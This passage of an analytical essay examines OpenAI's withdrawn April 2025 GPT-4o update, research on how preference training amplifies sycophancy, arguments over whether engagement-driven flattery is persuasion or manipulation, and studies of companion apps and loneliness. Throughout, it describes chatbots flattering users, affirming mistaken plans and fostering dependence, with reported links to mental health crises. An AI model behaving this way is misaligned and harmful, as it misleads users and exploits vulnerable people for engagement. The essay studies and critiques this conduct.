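The reward that OpenAI added in April measured approval. Neither its posts nor the Times investigation describes a reward for return visits, so this evidence does not show that OpenAI trained HH to maximise retention.

Return visits mattered later, when OpenAI compared the finished candidates. If the four employees are right, the company released the version that more people came back to daily, although the team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected. In that case, usage could shape the chatbot through the choice of which version to release, even though it was not part of the reward.

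It is harder to say how much return visits influenced this choice. HH did well on both user preference and daily return, so OpenAI might have released it even if it had looked only at preference. The accounts don't include the size of HH's advantage on either measure, and they don't show that flattery caused the higher rate of return. HH also had other changes, including a better memory, and people might come back to a chatbot because it remembers what they told it.

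The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, a summary of the Times investigation, claims more than the evidence supports. It reports as fact that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction, and that HH mostly agreed with users just to keep them talking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company that "turned a dial" and increased usage, but they say it destabilised some users inadvertently. The employees' accounts show that OpenAI tracked return visits, that HH did well on them, and that staff had doubts about its tone before release, but not that anyone wanted a flattering chatbot or chose flattery to bring people back.

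There is also no report of a particular belief that OpenAI wanted users to hold. It had no apparent interest in whether people thought well of soggy cereal. HH seems to have encouraged whatever the user brought to it. (Nobody reports having tested HH on matched users with opposite opinions, so its even-handedness is an inference from scattered examples.)

### An error, or what one should expect

There is a good case that the update was an engineering error. It violated OpenAI's Model Spec. The company's pre-release evaluations did not include a test for sycophancy, so the results its managers saw looked good. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned this work into a check on new models. When OpenAI realised what it had released, it changed the system prompt the same day, restored the old version and published a fairly detailed explanation.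 If it had wanted the model to flatter users, it could have dismissed the complaints as a matter of taste and waited for them to stop.

But the error was predictable. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had measured several kinds of sycophancy during reinforcement learning on human preferences. In one experiment, a 52-billion-parameter model became more likely to give biased feedback on users' work and to change its answers to suit users, but showed no clear trend in how often it repeated their mistakes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and that Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told them that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only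 foreseeable, it was foreseen".

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are more common among the high-scoring replies a model could already write than among its replies overall. Suppose a model drafts 100 replies to someone's business plan, and 30 are flattering. If 6 of the 10 highest-scoring drafts are flattering, training that favours those 10 will push the share of flattery from 30 per cent toward 60. If only 2 of the 10 are flattering, the same training will reduce it. The effect therefore depends on which replies people reward, and OpenAI concluded that its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sometimes favoured agreement.

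Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, already abandoned correct answers at a high rate. Validating people who ask for advice and avoiding direct criticism both increased sharply when models learned to imitate sample answers, before any reinforcement learning. Some of HH's flattery could have come from these earlier stages. These results do not contradict OpenAI's explanation of the April update, since rewarding approval can amplify a model's existing tendency to flatter.

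The events before and after HH seem more informative than this dispute about training stages. They look more like a gradual tendency that went too far in April than an isolated accident. Altman complained about more than one update, and users were sending him strange emails in March, which one would not expect if the previous version had been fine. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' preferences for some time, and according to the Journal, people inside the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

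How OpenAI discovered the problem also supports this. Its A/B test favoured HH. The company says it monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, but neither of its posts reports that people used ChatGPT less. The public complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may differ from the average user in an A/B test. A slightly less flattering version might have done just as well in the test without being mocked on social media, and OpenAI might then have kept it.

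Selecting for approval and return visits created a predictable pressure toward flattery, but it didn't make extreme flattery inevitable. Releasing HH in this form was a mistake that a test for sycophancy could have prevented, as could a manager who took Model Behavior's warning seriously. The quick rollback is good evidence that OpenAI did not want HH's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the company had stopped selecting for the things that helped produce it.

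Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count doesn't measure the effect of HH, because HH was the default for only a few days and some of the conversations began before it. A collection of cases also can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. If sycophancy contributed to the crises, OpenAI's quick response to HH would have prevented only part of the harm, because GG was in use for months.

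### Promises, new tests and the return of user signals

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy as part of its approval process. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, consider letting volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

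One of the earlier promises is more ambiguous. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not say how it would measure this. If it used return visits, the change might not have helped, because according to employees HH also did well on daily return. Asking people months later whether the chatbot's advice had been good would measure something different, but it would take much longer.

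OpenAI began to report results for sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the August 2025 release of GPT-5, quotes figures from the company's system card, a document about a model's safety tests. On a fixed set of messages designed to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy became 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, although OpenAI ran the tests itself and called the A/B results preliminary. The commentary also raises the concern that training against obvious flattery could produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

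OpenAI still used user preferences to train part of GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each question. OpenAI continually trains the router on signals that include measured correctness and how often users prefer a response. Using these signals to choose between two models leaves less room for flattery than using them to reward every sentence.

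OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an update on 3 October 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

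OpenAI could pursue this goal without flattery, since faster answers or better image generation could also bring in more daily users. But it had withdrawn HH after three days of public embarrassment, and six months later it was trying to raise a number closely related to the one on which HH had done so well. Turley's explanation for the problem also concerned how the chatbot related to people, after many users had complained that GPT-5 was cold. This suggests that the commercial pressure had survived the rollback. It doesn't show that OpenAI was about to repeat its mistake, since the company now had a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* later reported that daily and weekly users kept reaching record highs, but did not say whether the company had met the 5 per cent goal.

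At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red", OpenAI's highest level of urgency (Jacobs, *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, 2025). He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT while other work waited (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to answer more kinds of questions. He was willing to delay advertising for this, so his immediate priority seems to have been the product's popularity rather than revenue from each conversation.

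His memo also called for "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, took this to mean relying more on the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that this approach had significantly increased daily active users on the company's internal dashboards, and that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with its worst effects. "Better" could also mean filtering out feedback that rewards flattery, and the phrase doesn't make clear which he meant. Either way, by December Altman was asking staff to make better use of user feedback, which OpenAI had blamed for part of the failure in April.

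OpenAI's later tests cover whole conversations, where attachment to a chatbot is more likely to show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes tests in which a simulated user talks with the model at length about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance, and responds to what it writes. OpenAI introduced these tests before it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Instant. They measure the share of the model's messages that comply with safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant, and that its decline on emotional reliance was not statistically significant, so the decline may be real or due to chance.

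Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a test of one can miss the other. A chatbot could praise the man's restaurant plan without encouraging him to depend on it for company, and a safety policy on self-harm wouldn't apply either. To find flattery that increases usage, OpenAI would have to compare how sycophantic its candidate models are with how often people return to them, which it could do with data it already collects in its A/B tests.

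GPT-4o itself outlasted HH by almost ten months. OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite further protests. The company said publicly that few people still used the model. According to people briefed on the decision, officials also said in internal meetings that they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

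## The view that engagement-driven flattery is persuasion

Suppose a chatbot keeps praising a man's plan to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, because people who hear praise tend to come back. This is engagement-driven flattery: sycophancy that arises or survives because it raises engagement or retention. Nobody at the company has an opinion about the restaurant, but the man becomes surer of his plan and the company gets another visit. The argument for calling this persuasion goes as follows:

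1. The provider sets the goal, which is that people use its chatbot more or come back more often.
2. Whether they do depends partly on what they believe, for example that their idea is good, that the chatbot understands them, or that they should ask it again.
3. Training and testing favour replies that increase use. Where these beliefs increase use, training and testing favour replies that produce them.
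4. The system therefore changes people's beliefs as a means to the provider's end, even if nobody chose what those beliefs would be.
5. Changing people's beliefs as a means to one's own end is persuasion.

Meta and Chai provide good evidence for the first step and for the part of the third about selection. The second step is a psychological claim that their usage figures can't establish, since people also return out of habit or boredom. The fifth is a claim about what "persuasion" means.

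The beliefs in the second step also differ in how they benefit the provider. The provider gains if every user believes that the chatbot is perceptive and worth consulting, which comes close to a belief target. But it gains nothing from the restaurant plan in particular, and would benefit just as much if the man felt brilliant for keeping his money in the bank.

### Persuasion without a chosen belief

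Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defines persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts", so an attempt to change behaviour is enough. One of his examples is a slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling. The manufacturer and the casinos gain, while the players lose time and money, and Fogg doesn't mention what the players believe. An app tuned to keep someone typing past their bedtime fits his definition at least as well. The definition also covers reinforcing thoughts, and flattery often makes people surer of what they already thought.

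This definition may cover too much. Fogg also counts lowering barriers as a way for a tool to persuade. Chai found that a one-second delay shortened conversations slightly, so by this standard a company could persuade its users to chat longer by buying faster servers. Fogg himself thought the definition too broad to guide early research and suggested concentrating on changes in behaviour. The argument about flattery instead requires limiting the definition to cases where the provider influences behaviour through a belief.

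Recent definitions are similarly broad. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts any influence directed at changing belief or behaviour as persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Neither definition requires the influence to target beliefs. The report's discussion of manipulation includes products optimised for engagement, and it cites studies in which such products fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

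In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) anticipated persuasion in which nobody chooses the belief to promote. She advised AI developers not to fine-tune their models (train them further) on "naive customer feedback". She expected this feedback to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and lock in their misconceptions, even if no one tried to build a persuasive system. In one of her scenarios, assistants get the best feedback when they argue well for the user's position and present the other side weakly, so they learn to do more of both. This is persuasion by argument, even though the user supplied the conclusion. The thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update was roughly this kind of feedback.

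Barnes also explains that a system doesn't have to convince anyone permanently if people trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wears off. But she is less sure what to call the pursuit of engagement by itself. She quotes a leaked report, which she calls slightly dubious, about troll farms that ran large Facebook pages for money and posted whatever attracted the most engagement. She notes that this content may not have been meant to persuade.

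McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, considers it a central worry that persuasive AI could let a few powerful actors dominate the arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. The classification matters here because, if the argument from means to ends is right, a company could do this without favouring a side, by supplying most of the arguments on every side and selecting them for how well they bring people back.

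Some researchers distinguish flattery from persuasion. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) separates opinion change that comes from a model's bias and arguments from change that comes from its agreeableness. That distinction is needed to explain why people changed their minds, but it doesn't refute the fifth step, which concerns the purpose of the change. A car dealer may compliment a customer's taste or recite the mileage, and both are attempts to sell the car. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a "flattery trap" among its persuasion tactics because inflated praise lowers people's critical defences. But there the model is promoting a particular claim, whereas a chatbot tuned for return visits is promoting only its own continued use.

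### Whether persuasion needs an intention

The main objection is that persuasion requires an intention to produce a belief. Fogg agrees that it requires some intention. A rainstorm may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it hasn't persuaded them. If a company only wanted usage, the man's confidence in his restaurant might likewise be a side effect.

Fogg argues that machines have no intentions of their own but can inherit them from the people who create, distribute or adopt them. A provider that tunes a chatbot for return visits intends to change behaviour. Fogg adds that if an umbrella manufacturer could cause rain, the rain might count as a persuasive tactic. The manufacturer would care about rain only as a way to sell umbrellas, much as the provider wants visits and doesn't care about restaurants.

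An app can also inherit conflicting intentions. If someone downloads a companion app to practise talking about his feelings, Fogg would say that the app inherits an intention from him as well as from its maker. Fogg's account can therefore classify the app as persuasive without settling whose goal prevails when the two diverge, which is the question behind the user-versus-provider test.

A stricter objection is that persuaders must intend to change what someone believes, not just how they behave. *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) does define rational persuasion as involving an intention that the other person adopt an attitude for the reasons given. But the paper offers its conditions as jointly sufficient, to capture uncontroversial cases, which leaves open whether someone can persuade without meeting all of them.

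Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give a better answer by treating incentives and intent as separate questions. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward in training. To find such incentives, they suggest drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward. With a reward for return visits, one path might be:

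reply → the user thinks his plan is good → the user returns → reward

If this path exists, the system has an incentive to produce the belief, whatever its developers intended. If the system were rewarded for thumbs up, the third link would be a thumbs up instead. In both cases, the argument requires the path to run through the belief. If praise puts the man in a good mood and he returns because of that mood, his opinion of the plan is a by-product and the argument fails at its second step.

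A system may not act on an incentive if its training was too short or its data too limited. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for systems that reliably act on their incentives. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that intent in this sense doesn't show whether the system has a mind, and doesn't excuse its designers.

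They also describe ways to measure this, but researchers haven't agreed on any of them. Under one proposal, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A chatbot that flatters the restaurant plan had alternatives, and training rewarded it. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot foresees the man's belief, because developers can't simply look up what a language model expects to happen.

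Another proposal is to check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose users began returning more often after candid criticism. A finished model might go on flattering them, because it does not change until someone retrains it, but the company's next round of training and testing would probably favour candour. So the whole process of training, testing and release adapts, and the model is one product of that process. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommender systems, the software that chooses posts or videos. Repeated retraining and tuning could push such a system toward manipulative strategies that raise profits, even if each round optimises only a short-term measure.

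This seems to me the best reply to the objection, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition without intent would cover too much. A system trying random actions in training might do something harmful once, and it would be odd to call this manipulation just because the action happened to earn a reward. Engagement-driven flattery is different because it persists. The training process selected it for its effect, perhaps over many rounds. The third step is therefore essential. If a model learned to flatter by imitating sample answers, and its flattery made no difference to which version the company released, it wouldn't be persuading anyone for the company's benefit.

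People can also be responsible for effects they didn't intend. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that a manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. On that view, what a company knew matters a great deal. OpenAI could claim ignorance more plausibly before its Model Behavior team objected to HH than afterwards, and it could hardly claim ignorance for an update that repeated the mistake a year later.

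Relying on the model's own intentions could miss some flattery in practice. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, compares a model's written reasoning with what it tells the user. Praise falls under one of its categories if the reasoning shows an instrumental purpose and the praise helps advance a preset goal. This would catch a chatbot that plans to flatter a user, but it could miss one that became effusive through training, since that model may never write down a purpose. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users thought companies had chosen sycophancy to keep people engaged, while others considered it a by-product of training. Both groups could be right if selection is enough for persuasion.

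Carroll and colleagues say that people who know they are being influenced and meaningfully assent to it are persuaded, and that manipulation probably requires some covertness. By their usage, flattery that users don't recognise would be manipulation rather than persuasion. A defender of the argument can accept this by treating manipulation as one kind of persuasion, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* does. But that paper reserves "manipulation" for deliberate subversion of honesty and autonomy, so calling the flattery manipulation raises the question of intent again.

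### The dictionary objection

The publisher of a good dictionary also hopes to sell copies, and sales depend on readers believing the definitions are right. The publisher hires editors whose definitions inspire that belief. All five steps seem to apply, so the argument would count against the dictionary as well as the chatbot.

The usual reply is that a dictionary's entries don't vary with what pleases the reader. Someone who thinks "disinterested" means "bored" finds the same entry as everybody else, and may be annoyed by it. A chatbot's answers often do vary with what pleases the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which users merely stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the mistake 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

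An evaluator can measure this by posing as users who disagree, like Amira and Ben. *SWAY* (2026) traces such targeted prompt variations back to early controlled experiments on sycophancy. Suppose the evaluator asks 100 times whether the bus lane is safe while claiming to think it is, and 100 times while claiming to think it isn't. If the chatbot calls the lane safe 80 times in the first set and 30 times in the second, the user's stated opinion has changed how often it gives that answer by 50 percentage points, whereas a dictionary, which gives every user the same answer, would score zero.

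But some variation is harmless. A good teacher explains fractions differently to a child and to a nurse calculating a dose. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve learning. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. A user's opinion can also be evidence. If a bus driver says that the lane is dangerous, a sensible adviser will take this into account. So the reply has to concern variation in what the chatbot claims is true that isn't explained by evidence from the user.

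The opposite failure, in which the test passes flattery, is more serious. A chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant would pass because its answer never varies. So would a dictionary whose publisher printed flattering definitions of its readers' nationality in every copy. To catch these cases, one has to ask what the company or publisher would do if people liked something else and the facts stayed the same. The publisher of a good dictionary would keep the definitions, though it might use larger type or add more slang. A company whose chatbot praises every plan because praise brings people back would presumably stop the praise if it drove them away.

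This version of the reply is stronger but harder to apply, because an evaluator can't change what the whole public likes. A provider could partly test this by training the same model on groups of users with different tastes and comparing what the resulting versions claim. The publisher and the chatbot company both pursue their own ends through what people believe, but the facts constrain the dictionary's entries, whereas the flatterer's praise follows what people enjoy. Accepting this reply therefore means adding a condition to the fifth step of the original argument, one that concerns indifference to truth more than whose goal it was.

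### What the view must predict

If the argument is right, a chatbot tuned for return visits should change beliefs more than an otherwise identical one without that tuning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief shift as a measure of manipulation, building on work in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The same measure could test the argument on a system rewarded for return visits but given no objective about beliefs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied how flattery influences people's judgments, already provides evidence that flattery can have such effects.

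Belief change alone wouldn't be enough, because it could be a side effect. The belief also has to help bring people back. Suppose 30 per cent of users return within a week to a candid chatbot and 36 per cent to a flattering one. Researchers could then give a random half of the flattered users an honest, independent assessment of their plans. If only 31 per cent of this half came back, their beliefs probably accounted for most of the six-point gain. If 36 per cent still came back, flattery was working some other way, perhaps by making the conversation pleasant. (A fall would be harder to interpret than it looks, since people might also stop trusting a chatbot that had misled them. But trust in the chatbot is one of the beliefs in the second step.)

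Two experiments give some reason to doubt that computers always influence people through their beliefs. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattered group felt better, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than the neutral group did, although they knew that the praise had nothing to do with their work. Perhaps they believed it anyway, or perhaps a good mood raised all their ratings. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), people gave more help and worked longer when the computer was one that had helped them earlier rather than a different one. They seem to have been returning a favour, which doesn't require a false belief.

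Both experiments used computers far simpler than today's chatbots, and neither measured return visits over weeks. Meta's A/B tests measured use but not users' beliefs. A provider could measure both by adding a few questions about users' plans and opinions to the tests it already runs. If tuning a chatbot for return visits left those answers unchanged, or if correcting users' beliefs did not affect whether they came back, the flattery might still be objectionable, but it wouldn't be persuasion in the sense this argument relies on.

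## The view that it serves the user

A baker whose rye loaves sell out while the white ones go stale will bake more rye. She does it for the money, but her customers have in effect decided what she bakes. Defenders of chatbots tuned for return visits can see the provider in much the same way. Nobody has to open a companion app. People choose the warmer version when a company offers them two, come back to it the next evening, and object if the company takes it away. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they want, often more reliably than survey answers. If a provider trains its chatbot on those choices, its users have set the goal, and the chatbot should count as empowering under the user-versus-provider test.

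### OpenAI's defence of return visits

OpenAI made a version of this argument in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), published about three months after it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same reason.

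In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT explains a patient's lab results and suggests questions for her doctor. She might leave after five minutes and not return until her next blood test, yet still be a loyal user. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which a company trying to maximize time spent would be unlikely to add.

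OpenAI claims that its goals are aligned with its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. Renewals are better evidence of real help than visits are, since people have to pay to renew but may open an app out of habit. But this argument applies mainly to subscribers, and OpenAI now also earns ad revenue from people who have never paid for ChatGPT.

If users return to a product at a high rate, they don't find it worthless, but they may be returning for reasons other than its usefulness. The update that OpenAI withdrew had also done well on daily return, and the company admits in the same post that the updated model sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what was helpful.

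### The protests over GPT-4o

Complaints are better evidence than visits in one way, because people who write to a company have presumably thought about what they stand to lose. GPT-4o's users complained twice, and after the first protest, in August 2025, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), some had said they needed more time to move creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company says it used this feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people choose a friendly tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, since only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

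The second protest didn't change the company's decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived while Sam Altman was on a live podcast. Some users tried to build copies of it through OpenAI's service for developers, which still offered the model. One wrote that any model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

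Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1 per cent meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of daily users, so the real number may be several times higher. Madhyamam reports that some users disputed the 0.1 per cent figure and argued that access barriers and default settings affect which model people choose. They have a point, because free users, the great majority, had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Its share among people who had the option was therefore much higher than 0.1 per cent, and those people still had to select it instead of accepting the default.

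Defaults are a general problem for revealed preference. Someone who never opened the model menu hasn't shown that she prefers GPT-5.2, just as someone who used GPT-4o when it was the default didn't show that she wanted its flattery.

Protests also don't show what kind of attachment people had, since people would complain about losing a good therapist and regular gamblers would complain about losing their casino. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks a friendly chatbot could help socially ostracised or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. She also expects some people will grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

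The retirement also counts against the claim that OpenAI simply follows its users, because the company withdrew the model over the objections of the people who cared about it most. If OpenAI was right to do so because the model was harming some of them, then these users' choices were a poor guide to what would serve them.

### Whether companion apps make people less lonely

Return visits would be stronger evidence that the apps serve their users if other evidence showed that the apps help. The best-known evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which collected 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika, a companion app. Of these, 19.5 per cent mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT reviews. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness gave an average of 4.73 stars, against 3.96 for the other Replika reviews. People who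 write reviews may be unusually enthusiastic, but these reviewers at least said in their own words why they valued the app.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with a chatbot that they built themselves on OpenAI's models. In one, they randomly assigned people to spend fifteen minutes on different activities and measured their loneliness before and after:

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
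|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking with the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a person. People who watched YouTube had a smaller drop, which was not statistically significant. The groups were small, partly because the team excluded about half of its 601 recruits, who had failed a comprehension check, but the results held when it included them.

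A second experiment lasted a week. People talked with the chatbot for fifteen minutes a day, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Across the 314 people who finished the week with the chatbot, loneliness fell from an average of 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. But it also declined over the week in the control group, about as fast. People about to start a session were on average roughly as lonely as people who had never used the chatbot, which suggests that most of the relief had worn off by the next day. (The control group also had no pleasant activity of its own, so some of the relief could have come from having something to do.)

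Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger quotes, praises the work as rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness", and "momentary" seems right. Momentary relief can be worth having, as with a painkiller, but it also gives people a reason to come back the next day.

Longer trials have found less benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health (roughly, how satisfied people are with their relationships and social lives) or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. In the first two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, but this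 difference had disappeared by the end.

In another trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about nine per cent. Students who chatted with Sam felt less negative than those who kept a journal, but no less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and the researchers think it may not have reduced loneliness because students could not care for it in return. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, notes that students have many opportunities to meet people, so companions might still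 help someone more isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

Both trials also recorded whether people continued once nobody was asking them to. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's study, 22 per cent of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62 per cent of those who had played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that this complicates the idea that companion apps are inherently addictive. As a revealed preference, it also counts against Replika. In the student trial, those texting another student were the most likely to carry on, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. The activities that people kept up most were also the ones that had helped them most, which supports the view that people return to what helps them.

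Among people who are already using a chatbot, however, heavy use may be a sign of unmet need. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* includes data from an older app, Cleverbot, in which conversations that mentioned loneliness averaged 34 minutes, compared with 18 for other conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week study of 981 people using ChatGPT, those who spent more time with it each day were slightly lonelier at the end and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and social they were at the start. The researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the extra use or the other way round. A provider can't tell from time spent whether someone stays because the chatbot is relieving her loneliness or because she is still lonely.

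These trials tested whether talking with a chatbot helps. None compared a chatbot tuned for return visits with the same chatbot before the tuning, so they can't show whether the tuning itself serves users.

### Comfort as a legitimate goal

Much of what people want from a companion has nothing to do with knowledge. A man whose wife has died may want someone to talk to at two in the morning, and it would be odd to fault the conversation for not improving his reasoning. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, put this argument briefly in an interview, *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (Rödder, 2026). When Rödder suggested that charging for intimate features might tie people more closely to the app, Kuyda replied, "If it helps you feel better – why not?"

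She is right that comfort is a good goal, and a chatbot that provides it on request serves the user. But this is not epistemic empowerment, because the widower is no better at reaching true beliefs than before. The user-versus-provider test has only two categories, so his chatbot counts as empowering merely because the goal was his.

It also matters whether the comfort depends on a false belief. The chatbot could keep the widower company without making any claim about the world. The man who wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant may also feel better after an evening's conversation, but that is because the chatbot has told him the plan is sound. If he had wanted only comfort, sympathy over the hard decision would have been enough.

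Companion apps can also encourage a false belief about themselves. De Freitas and colleagues quote an advertisement in which Replika says it "genuinely cares about you", although they hold that such systems can't feel care or concern. Kuyda says that Replika tells users it is an AI and doesn't need to seem human. The fifteen-minute experiment partly supports her, because people who knew they were talking with a chatbot still felt less lonely afterwards. But a person can know that a companion isn't human and still believe that it cares.

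### Overriding adults' choices

In 2020 some OpenAI employees worried about letting Replika use the company's technology, because emotionally vulnerable people were relying on the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that others argued adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, but OpenAI returned to this argument when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, saying it was working toward a ChatGPT for adults based on "treating adults like adults".

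The objection is that critics of engagement put their own judgment above that of users. If a woman spends an hour each evening with a companion app and says she enjoys it, an outsider who insists that this isn't her real goal is being paternalistic. This is a serious reason not to take the app away from her, but a much weaker reason not to call it persuasive, since calling it that takes nothing away from her. Even if a rule stopped the provider from training on return visits, she could still talk to the app for as long as she liked.

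The objection also assumes that her choices show what she wanted, but they are weaker evidence of that when the provider has influenced them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app benefits 50 of its 100 users. At first, 40 per cent of those 50 return the next day, and 10 per cent of the others do. That makes 20 people who return and benefit, and 5 who return and don't. A return is then a fairly good sign of benefit, since 80 per cent of returning users benefit. The provider then tunes the app for return visits until the rates are 60 and 50 per cent. Now 30 people return and benefit, and 25 return and don't. Returns have more than doubled, but only about 55 per cent of returning users benefit, so a return is weaker evidence that the app has helped someone.

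Loneliness makes this worse, because people who badly want company are less free to refuse it. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. That is too harsh when the user has friends and enjoys the app as well, but it describes a real risk for someone with nobody else to talk to.

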